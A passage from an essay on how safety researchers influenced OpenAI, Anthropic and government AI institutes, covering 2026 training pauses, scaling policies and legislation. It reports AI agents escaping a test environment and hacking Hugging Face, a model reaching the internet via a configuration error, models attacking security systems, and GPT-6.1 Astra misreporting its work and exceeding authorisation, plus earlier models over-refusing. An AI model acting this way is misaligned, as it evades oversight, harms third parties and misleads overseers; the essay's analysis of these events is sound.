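By his own account, Leike had standing and a senior post but could not change how the company divided its resources. This is one side of a dispute, but he gave up a powerful job over it, and his complaint about compute matches what the anonymous sources said.

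OpenAI dissolved Superalignment and moved its work into other research groups. John Schulman took over the alignment research, then left for Anthropic that August. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as a person) had left. *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reported that some of the remaining staff complained that OpenAI had released o1, its first reasoning model, too early.

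Besides Superalignment, OpenAI in autumn 2023 had a Safety Systems team, which worked on releasing its best models safely, and was starting a Preparedness team to measure dangerous capabilities such as carrying out cyberattacks. That December the company published its Preparedness Framework, a responsible scaling policy, which is a set of company rules that require stronger safeguards for more capable models. An older board, run jointly with Microsoft, approved the release of models above a certain capability level but had no authority over training.

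The Preparedness Framework outlasted the Superalignment team. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for models that reach its "High" capability threshold, and during development as well for those that reach "Critical". Testing for these capabilities is also applied safety work, but it draws little on RLHF, and OpenAI assigned it to a different team from Leike's.

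### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI had already made one smaller pause before the public knew of any serious incident. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how employees tried out a model trained to work on its own for long periods. The model failed in ways the company's tests had missed. In one case, IT Brief UK reported, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then let some employees use the model again.

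Limited use had resumed several weeks before OpenAI published this account on 20 July, so the pause almost certainly came before that month's break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The pause is therefore useful evidence that OpenAI's staff could stop something without a scandal prompting them. But the model was only in internal use, so OpenAI gave up little by pausing it.

The August pause was more disruptive. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, and reviewed each project before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

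OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a forthcoming model called Astra as a second reason for slowing down. On 6 August, after several days of internal tests and some expert assessments, the company decided that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability in cyberattacks. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The next day, OpenAI announced the finding in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

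The break-in best explains the two-week pause, because OpenAI stopped the kind of work that had led to the break-in. The test results better explain the restrictions on Astra, which had no part in the break-in. OpenAI had written the relevant rule before it had a model that could trigger it, and acted within a day of deciding the rule might apply. It did not name the staff who argued for the pause or the restrictions.

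OpenAI also faced strong outside pressure by then. Lawmakers were calling for new controls, and Rep. Lieu's office was publicising a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. In May, OpenAI (2026) had tied parts of its safety practices to California's AI transparency law and the EU's code of practice. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so ignoring the Critical threshold would have carried a legal risk. This pressure may explain why OpenAI acted on the mere possibility that Astra had crossed the threshold.

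OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that the expanded monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the model activity being monitored. It had promised Superalignment the same percentage, but of a different total. OpenAI was more willing to commit resources to reducing the near-term risk of another break-in than to Superalignment's research on systems that did not exist yet.

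The August rules also shifted the burden of proof from stopping work to continuing it. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Leike's team, by contrast, had to ask for resources and could be refused.

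Safety staff also supplied the evidence that let OpenAI release Astra. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level but judged its safeguards sufficient for release. One test gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack those systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI released Astra that month with limits on its most advanced cyber abilities. The company had not published an earlier release date, so outsiders cannot work out how long the safety work delayed the release.

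The second large pause began after 20 September, when a model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access and contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company said its monitor, a second model that watches the one in training, detected the problem, as The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reported. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the training environment and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. It resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

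OpenAI would not have paused in September without the incident. But a company without the monitor might have missed the incident, or noticed it only when an outsider complained. Safety methods therefore deserve more credit here than in July, when OpenAI's agents reached other companies' systems. The two incidents came close together, though, and a second escape would have been very hard to defend if OpenAI had carried on.

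By December, OpenAI was describing this pause as a competitive sacrifice that it had made without knowing whether other laboratories applied similar standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). It said this in a proposal for common industry standards, under which more careful companies would no longer be at a disadvantage. OpenAI had an interest in making the sacrifice sound large, and it gave no figure.

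### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. No known incident prompted the decision. OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The company said Astra was not among the models whose training it had paused that month.

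Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily on hard tasks than its predecessor but was worse at telling users truthfully what it had done. She said it also went beyond what users had authorised and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes her as saying that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off.

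Of the large decisions of 2026, whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the one that OpenAI's safety staff most plausibly changed. They ran tests and found that the model fell short of a standard, and the company gave up a planned release. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* noted that this happened just before OpenAI's annual developer conference, on the day Anthropic launched a new model. If OpenAI had cared only about its image that week, it would have had good reason to release something.

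The decision may also have been purely commercial. Altman told CNBC that it was part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Programmers do not want an assistant that misreports the changes it has made to their code. OpenAI had released the previous Astra less than a month earlier and planned to train later models from the same base, so it could skip this version without losing much. The decision would be stronger evidence of influence if GPT-6.1 Astra had been popular with test users and dangerous in a way they did not notice.

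Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI in June and was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. He publicised that request on the same Monday that OpenAI announced its decision, so the request probably did not cause the decision. The lawsuit may still have made the test results harder to ignore, because releasing a model after recording that it deceives users more than the last one did would give a plaintiff useful evidence. If so, the decision depended on both the safety testing and the legal risk.

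### Did influence disappear in 2024 or survive in the rules?

On one reading, safety researchers lost their influence when Superalignment collapsed, and OpenAI changed course in 2026 only because its agents had attacked other organisations. Gaps in OpenAI's monitoring support this view. Before July, it focused on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and left some runs that used tools unmonitored. California's attorney general takes a similar view in a November lawsuit, which alleges 80 incidents of lost control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported.

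The other reading gives more credit to the staff and methods that remained. If an incident frightens a company into stopping, somebody has to decide what to stop, how to test the repairs and when to restart. OpenAI could act quickly in August because it already had capability thresholds, tests for them and some monitoring. It also said its stricter alignment requirements built on research already under way.

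OpenAI has since given its safety staff more power, at least on paper. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document the risks before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument with evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Dissent would be recorded, and senior leaders, including the head of safety, would have to give approval. As far as anyone has disclosed, Leike's team had no comparable right to stop a training run. But OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, and the guidelines don't cover deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out.

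Some of this had become practice by November. Any task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety justification, according to The Insider, and a central system can stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these judgements and a committee of the board may oversee them. This leaves unclear whose decision stands when either body disagrees with the company's executives.

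The second reading better explains the Astra restrictions and the shelved release, while the first better explains the August training pause. Neither strongly supports the idea that researchers build up credibility through useful work and use it later. Nobody who wrote the 2017 paper still worked at OpenAI in 2026. The methods that mattered were mostly capability tests, alignment tests and monitors, which other people ran under rules that no longer depended on one researcher's reputation. Leike's public resignation may have helped strengthen those rules, but nobody has shown that it did.

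Internal records could separate the two readings:

| Evidence | Influence had disappeared | Influence had survived |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff's requests before July 2026 | They asked for wider monitoring or offline training and leaders refused | Leaders had already approved these changes and the break-in sped them up |
| The first proposal to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | It came from lawyers or product managers | It came from safety researchers, and product managers opposed it |
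| Compute for alignment research | It stayed low after 2024, while spending on monitoring rose after July 2026 | It had recovered before the break-in |
| Refusals by the head of safety | Executives overrule them once public attention fades | They hold for a profitable model, with no recent incident |

California's lawsuit could reveal some of these records if the court orders OpenAI to hand over internal messages. The staff's requests from before July 2026 would be the most informative because they would show how OpenAI treated its safety researchers when no outsider was watching. For now, the best public evidence from that period is the small pause over the long-running model.

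## Anthropic and the plan to influence the industry from the frontier

At the end of 2020 Dario Amodei, Christiano's former manager, left OpenAI with a group of colleagues who doubted that its leaders took the risks of powerful AI seriously. They founded Anthropic the next year. As executives, they could give their own safety researchers the chips that Leike's team later failed to get. But OpenAI and Google would keep building models whatever Anthropic did, so the founders' plan depended on changing what governments and other companies did. If the plan failed, they would only have added a competitor to a race they considered dangerous.

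### Why a safety company builds frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave the company's reasons for working on frontier models. The worst problems might appear only in models close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as debate, work only with large models, and researchers need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. If future models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will probably require experiments on large models. Anthropic admitted a "difficult trade-off", because building powerful models for safety research may speed up the arrival of dangerous ones. But it thought vital research would go much more slowly if the most careful researchers stayed far behind the frontier.

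Most of this extends Christiano's research argument for RLHF to a whole company. The influence argument is limited to one sentence, which suggests that developers may invest more in alignment if it makes their models more valuable. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak objected that Anthropic had not explained why other laboratories would pay attention to its safety work, or how its founders, funders and employees would resist their strong incentives to move faster.

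Anthropic's leaders answered the first objection with the idea of a "race to the top". *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, delivered in November 2023, urged companies and countries to build on one another's safety frameworks. Anthropic (2026) later described the intended process, in which the company would adopt and announce a safeguard, rivals would have a reason to match it, and the practice would become an industry standard or inform a law.

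Anthropic has to be near the frontier for this plan to work, because a safeguard on a weak model doesn't show that a leading company can adopt it and stay competitive. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 after years at Open Philanthropy, found that policymakers cared enormously about whether a practice would slow the industry down. He concluded that governments can much more easily require practices that developers already follow.

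Matuschak's objection about incentives has become more serious. In 2026 Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed draft papers with the US securities regulator, a step towards selling shares to the public.

Amodei has answered by pointing to what the company gave up. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that Anthropic had spent years studying the inner workings of models when this had no commercial value. He also said it had held back the first version of its model, Claude, for about six months, partly because it did not want to start a race. This was shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If Amodei's account is right, the delay was a costly decision that less worried founders would probably not have made. But it did not restrain OpenAI, and the race started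 anyway.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's best-known safety technique also suited its business. Under RLHF, people had to read large numbers of harmful exchanges and choose the least bad answers, and nobody could easily say what standards their combined choices had taught the model. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model make these judgements instead, guided by 16 short written principles that they called a constitution. The method works as follows:

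1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. The researchers prompt the model to criticise its answer in the light of a principle picked at random, and then to rewrite it. They do this four times, picking a principle each time.
3. They train a second model to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
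4. The second model writes pairs of answers to harmful requests. Another model picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle.
5. The researchers fit a reward model to these choices and use it for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

People still judged helpfulness. The reward model learned from about 135,000 human comparisons of how helpful answers were and about 183,000 AI comparisons of how harmful they were.

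Bai and colleagues tested the result by having contractors talk to pairs of models and choose the better answers, which gave about 10,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,000 for harmlessness. The contractors found the constitutional models less harmful than RLHF models that were similarly helpful. Anthropic's earlier RLHF models had often dodged difficult questions because raters had rewarded them for refusing, whereas the constitutional models usually explained their objections.

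Some of that advantage may have come from the test itself. Bai and colleagues had told the contractors to prefer the less evasive of two harmless answers, an instruction they had not given when collecting the data for the earlier models. Too much training also made the models preachy, and some answered almost any harmful request by telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for."

### The alignment tax

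The alignment tax, which OpenAI had measured for InstructGPT, can be a loss of performance. If a model solves 80 of 100 programming problems before safety training and 76 afterwards, the tax is four problems, or 5% of its original performance. The tax can also be extra money or time, for instance when a safeguard makes each answer more expensive.

Anthropic's early methods had a low alignment tax. In April 2022, Bai and colleagues reported that RLHF made small models worse at many standard tests, but that models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did as well or better after it. Constitutional AI then reduced the need for human labels and led to fewer unhelpful refusals, which customers dislike.

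Safety methods with few drawbacks spread easily, so their spread is weak evidence of influence. Google researchers reported in 2023 that AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback for training models to summarise text. A company that adopted AI feedback after reading their results might only have wanted to save money on human raters.

Anthropic's defences against weapons misuse are better evidence because they have a real cost. They are classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. In a test Anthropic published in early 2025, one version cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4%, but made the model about 24% more expensive to run. Anthropic says it developed classifiers of this kind to comply with its own responsible scaling policy. Karnofsky, who advised on the policy, thinks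 the company would not have reached the same level of protection without a very similar policy, because the work needed help from people in many departments who had other priorities. He was less sure that the work deserved so much effort.

### How scaling policies spread

Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If a model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, for example, the company had to have stronger protections against misuse and theft. It committed to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Amodei told the CFR audience that within a few months of Anthropic's announcement, "the other companies all followed suit".

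The order of events gives him some support, but governments were active in the same months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, make voluntary safety promises at the White House |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its responsible scaling policy |
| October 2023 | OpenAI announces its Preparedness team; leading companies publish safety policies at the British government's request |
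| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework; four days later, 16 companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks |

OpenAI's framework is stronger evidence of copying than Google DeepMind's, because it appeared three months after Anthropic's and had a similar structure of capability thresholds and matching safeguards. But OpenAI announced the work just as the British government was asking companies for their policies on the same subject. Google DeepMind published its framework eight months after Anthropic's, in the week before the Seoul summit, so it looks more like a response to the summit. Most of the companies that published later had promised at Seoul to do so, so Anthropic's example was at most one of their reasons.

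The companies may also have got the idea from a common source. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that Christiano's Alignment Research Center had first suggested such policies. Karnofsky worked with METR, formerly the centre's evaluation team, to develop the idea and pitch it to companies. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so personal networks may help explain why Anthropic adopted it first.

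Even so, Anthropic probably affected the form the policies took. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Sophie Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks and say that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. A government can ask for a safety policy without deciding what goes into it, and companies under time pressure tend to start from an existing document. Some of these companies went further. OpenAI, for example, introduced classifiers for biological risks after Anthropic had done so, at a cost to itself. By then, OpenAI had also built models that were approaching dangerous capabilities, so it may have needed the classifiers under its own framework.

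### Dropping the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and its commitment to protect its models against theft by states became a recommendation. It kept the protections already in place. It also promised a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

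Anthropic gave three reasons. First, tests had been less conclusive than it had hoped. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved towards promoting growth and competitiveness. Third, one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. RAND, a research organisation, considers it currently impossible to secure a model against the most capable state attackers, and says doing so will probably require help from national security agencies.

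Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, also argued that the old policy made it harder to assess models honestly. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop work, possibly for years. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed them, although he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements. He also doubted that a pause by one company would alarm anyone while the evidence was so ambiguous, and thought some rivals would welcome it as an opportunity.

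The most obvious criticism of the change is that it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model whose risks it considers unacceptable. Williams and Freund worried about this, and about other companies using the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more about their risks. They also pointed out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. If acting alone puts any company at too great a disadvantage, they argued, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

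They nevertheless came to see the new version more favourably. The old promise had always had an escape clause, which at first applied only in an extreme emergency and later whenever a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an open admission to a promise they expected it to break. But many people had thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. If the promise helped the company recruit staff or win trust, the company gained those benefits without ever having to act on it.

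The change is a setback for the race to the top. Rivals followed Anthropic in publishing a policy, which took little effort, and some followed it in using classifiers, which took a moderate amount. Anthropic has now concluded that they would not follow it in the most demanding measures, and that it should not take these alone. Under the new policy, it adopts stronger safeguards if competitors do or if it has a clear lead, so it is waiting for others to act first on the most demanding measures.

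The new policy has also changed. Anthropic lists three more versions from April and May, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Frequent revision may be sensible when models change fast, but it makes the policy harder for rivals to copy and for outsiders to enforce.

### California's two bills

Anthropic's influence on legislation is easier to trace because earlier drafts of bills stay on record. In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and give "reasonable assurance" that it would not cause a catastrophe. The state could have sued them for inadequate precautions before any harm occurred, and a new state agency would have issued guidance.

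In July Anthropic offered to support the bill if lawmakers changed it. It argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so the law should hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes and let them choose their own precautions. The next month lawmakers dropped the new agency from the bill, lowered the standard to "reasonable care" and largely limited lawsuits to cases where harm had happened or was imminent. Wiener said the changes addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. Amodei then wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it in September.

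This counts as influence because the legislature changed its decision partly at Anthropic's request, but the changes weakened the bill. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, counts five of Anthropic's nine requests as fully met and three as partly met, and complains that the company never formally supported the bill. He compares its position on enforcement to a law that punishes reckless drivers only after a crash. The comparison is awkward for Anthropic because the company had warned in 2023 that AI might cause an irreversible catastrophe. In Anthropic's defence, a narrower bill had a better chance of becoming law, and the letter to Newsom undercut the claim that no frontier developer could accept the bill. Samin also claims that Anthropic tried to kill the bill, but this rests partly on anonymous sources.

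Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, was less demanding. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, and protect staff who raise concerns. In September 2025, shortly after lawmakers removed a requirement for outside audits, Anthropic became the first major developer to endorse the bill. Newsom signed it that month.

SB 53 is probably the best evidence for the race to the top. It gives legal force to a practice that Anthropic introduced two years earlier. Williams and Freund say that company frameworks also served as a foundation for New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. However, SB 53 mostly leaves the content of each framework to the company. A developer can rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did five months later, as long as it publishes the new one with its reasons.

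After the veto, experts advising Newsom also recommended more transparency, so California might have passed something similar without Anthropic. Besides relying on its reputation for safety, the company gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation.

Anthropic was less helpful in New York, where Jack Clark, its head of policy at the time, warned in 2025 that fines under the RAISE Act could threaten smaller companies. The bill's sponsor replied that it applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on computing for their models.

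### The Pentagon and the call to slow down

The US military found Claude useful enough to run on classified networks. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, three days after the new scaling policy took effect, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to declare the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked much of the government's action.

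Anthropic had gained access to the Pentagon by offering a useful product, but this did not give it a veto, because the government could turn to a competitor. OpenAI said its agreement contained similar limits, though critics doubted that its wording was as strict. Anthropic's stand may therefore have affected the terms OpenAI asked for.

Amodei asked for much more in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He wrote that AI systems were starting to speed up their own improvement across the industry, and proposed three steps: developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies, developers would coordinate on the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could take alone.

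Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and said that Meta had already delayed a model over safety concerns. Trump rejected new guardrails, but on 29 September he and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

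Altman's promise came so soon after Anthropic's that the essay almost certainly prompted it. It is doubtful that the essay changed much else. OpenAI's September pause and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra had other causes. OpenAI's December proposal for common standards comes closer to what Amodei asked for, but a proposal alone doesn't slow development. Anthropic itself released two new models within 16 days of the essay.

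Public alarm also helps to explain why rivals were so agreeable. The essay appeared two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and days after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Executives already facing investigations had good reason to sound cautious. Amodei's position let him propose terms that rivals had to answer, which few campaigners could have done. However, rivals accepted only the terms that did not require them to slow down.

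### Is the seat at the table worth having?

Oliver Habryka, Christiano's opponent in the debate over RLHF, had described the plan in January 2023, before Anthropic released a model. He said the company would do a great deal of capabilities research to get "a seat at the table when AI gets really dangerous", and its leaders would then behave better than everyone else. He did not think such a plan was bound to fail, but he thought it depended on the character of Anthropic's leaders. He felt hardly more able to judge their character than that of the people who ran FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed in fraud two months earlier. Without trust in its leaders, he saw Anthropic as just another competitor in an arms race.

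The events of 2026 answer part of this. Anthropic accepted the loss of government business rather than give up its two limits on military use. Habryka could not have counted on that kind of behaviour in 2023. But the limits concerned how the government used a model, and gave Anthropic no reason to stop building better ones. The company gave up its promise to pause development when keeping it began to look damaging to the company.

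Other critics say the founders had done serious damage before Anthropic existed. Amodei led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. According to the journalist Karen Hao, he argued for scaling up language models as fast as possible while delaying their release, so that OpenAI would have time to make them safe before others caught up. Some colleagues wanted to go more gradually. In 2020 several future founders of Anthropic also published the scaling laws, which showed that models improve predictably with more data and computing power. Competitors could then see where to invest. Critics consider this far more harmful than RLHF.

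Amodei's defenders reply that someone else would soon have scaled up the same models, with less concern for safety. Hao's reporting suggests that this would not have happened soon. Google had invented the underlying technology, but its leaders did not commit to very large models until ChatGPT alarmed them. However, Amodei had no part in releasing ChatGPT. OpenAI's lead might have been worth having if the company had used it for safety work, but Amodei's plan failed because he left.

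Anthropic later advanced the frontier as well. The investor Dustin Moskovitz and the writer Gwern both came away from talks with Amodei believing that Anthropic would not release models better than its competitors' best. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it described as an advance on the state of the art. Some employees have said that holding back was once a priority but never a commitment. Even if they are right, Anthropic let important supporters believe it would hold back when it had not promised to.

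Samin argues that nobody can force Anthropic's leaders to keep their word. Members of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its board. But Anthropic's agreement with its investors is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the directors the trust appoints could dismiss Amodei. A large enough majority of shareholders might also be able to change the trust's powers. Samin found that the 2024 version of Anthropic's scaling policy dropped a commitment to plan the company's finances for a pause, and that Anthropic didn't announce the change. A week before releasing its first model under the stronger safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the protection those safeguards had to provide against theft by employees. It had also asked some departing staff to sign secret agreements not to criticise it. After Habryka made the agreements public,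 Anthropic promised not to enforce them.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought Samin had mixed evidence with inference and made too little allowance for leaders who honestly change their minds. He wanted critics to name a standard and measure Anthropic against it. Compared with other developers, Anthropic does fairly well on several of these points. For the influence argument, though, the relevant standard is whether the company would give up its place at the frontier if safety required it, and none of its known rules would force it to.

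Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, accepted much of this when he joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help write the principles that Claude should follow. He put the chance that technology of this kind destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thought no private company should be able to impose such a risk. In his view, no developer, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He wrote that a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and that he wished he were more confident it would.

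He joined because he thought a frontier developer could do things that outsiders could not, such as setting an example in testing for danger, sharing credible evidence of risk and supporting regulation. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. He also argued that a safety researcher can do good at a company that does harm overall, so people who doubt Anthropic's value could still reasonably work there. To protect his independence, he got the company's agreement that he could publish his views on AI without its approval, except when writing about his work there, and he planned his finances so that he could afford to leave. He admitted that his colleagues and shares might still affect his judgement, and that he was helping to concentrate safety researchers in one company.

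Carlsmith had earned this access through years of writing about AI risk at a distance from the companies, not by improving a product. Karnofsky, who rewrote the scaling policy, came from the same grant-maker. Both belonged to a circle that Anthropic's founders already knew and respected. When a company's leaders share their fears, people can evidently also gain access through personal connections and work far removed from its products.

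## Human feedback researchers in the American and British safety institutes

RLHF gave companies a better product to sell. Government departments have no chatbot to improve, so any influence the technique's developers gained over governments must have come from their expertise or from a reputation that officials respected. Hollander's theory gives some reason to doubt that a reputation would carry over from one group to another. Yet in April 2024 two researchers who had led RLHF work at OpenAI took senior technical posts in government, Paul Christiano at the US AI Safety Institute and Geoffrey Irving at its British counterpart.

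### How the governments described them

The British institute began in 2023 as a taskforce, and the government gave it a longer-term role after the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, announced Irving's appointment as a research director on 5 February 2024. In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) wrote that Irving was "best known for" his work on debate between AI systems. He added that Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and co-led a Google team that used neural networks to prove theorems. Hogarth did not mention RLHF, although Irving had led the OpenAI team that applied it to GPT-2.

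The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Christiano head of AI safety on 16 April, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. His job was to design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for capabilities that matter to national security, and to advise on reducing the risks. In the full version of the announcement, the Department of Commerce credited him first with founding the Alignment Research Center to do theoretical research, then with starting the evaluation work that became METR. It listed his work on RLHF third, calling RLHF "a foundational technical AI safety technique".

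Press officers write such biographies to impress the public, so the order may not reflect what persuaded Raimondo. But Christiano's new job was largely testing, and his evaluation work had prepared him for that much more directly than RLHF. Evaluating real models is also applied safety work, so his appointment supports the influence argument in general, though RLHF has only a small part in it. Irving's appointment fits the argument less well. Debate was still a research proposal in 2024, so Hogarth was praising him mainly for work that companies did not use in their products.

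### Scarce experience and familiar faces

Both governments needed people who understood frontier models, and few such people worked outside the companies. Hogarth's main measure of the institute's performance was his staff's combined years of frontier AI experience, which he reported had risen from 150 to 168 between November and January. An engineer who had spent eight years making models more powerful would have added as much to that total as Irving did.

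Irving's standing among researchers was also useful to the government for recruitment, whether or not ministers knew anything about his work. When Hogarth was hiring the first staff in July 2023, a potential recruit said Hogarth might get some good people but doubted he would ever get someone like Irving. Hogarth repeated the story in his announcement and invited readers who wanted to work with Irving and his colleagues to apply.

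The other senior appointments show that neither government required a background in applied safety work. Christiano's new colleagues in the American leadership included an anthropologist who had managed defence research programmes and a political philosopher from Stanford. Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, became a research director in Britain at the same time as Irving.

Jade Leung gained the closest access to a head of government. She had studied AI governance at Oxford and advised OpenAI on governance and policy before joining the British institute in October 2023, where she became chief technology officer. In August 2025 she also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser, reporting directly to Keir Starmer and his technology secretary (UKTN, 2025). Her career suggests that experience at a frontier developer helps, even if it doesn't involve developing a technique.

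Personal connections probably mattered too, because most people who had worked on catastrophic risk before 2023 knew or knew of one another. Hogarth and a ministerial adviser recruited many of the first British staff themselves. But no public record shows who recommended Irving or Christiano, or which other candidates the governments considered.

### The objections to Christiano

Christiano's connections caused him trouble before he started. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over his expected appointment. It cited two anonymous sources who it said had direct knowledge of the situation. One claimed that the institute had rushed him through the hiring process, and the appointment was said to come directly from Raimondo.

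The staff reportedly objected to Christiano's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, the view that the distant future deserves high priority. They feared these ties would compromise the institute's objectivity. Critics of the movement say its concern with human extinction distracts from present harms such as bias and misinformation.

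NIST was already facing complaints about its links to the same circle. In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties criticised it for planning to award research grants without announcing a competition. One possible recipient was RAND, which VentureBeat described as having ties to effective altruism and the AI industry. The dispute did not directly involve Christiano, but it helps explain why some staff might have suspected favouritism.

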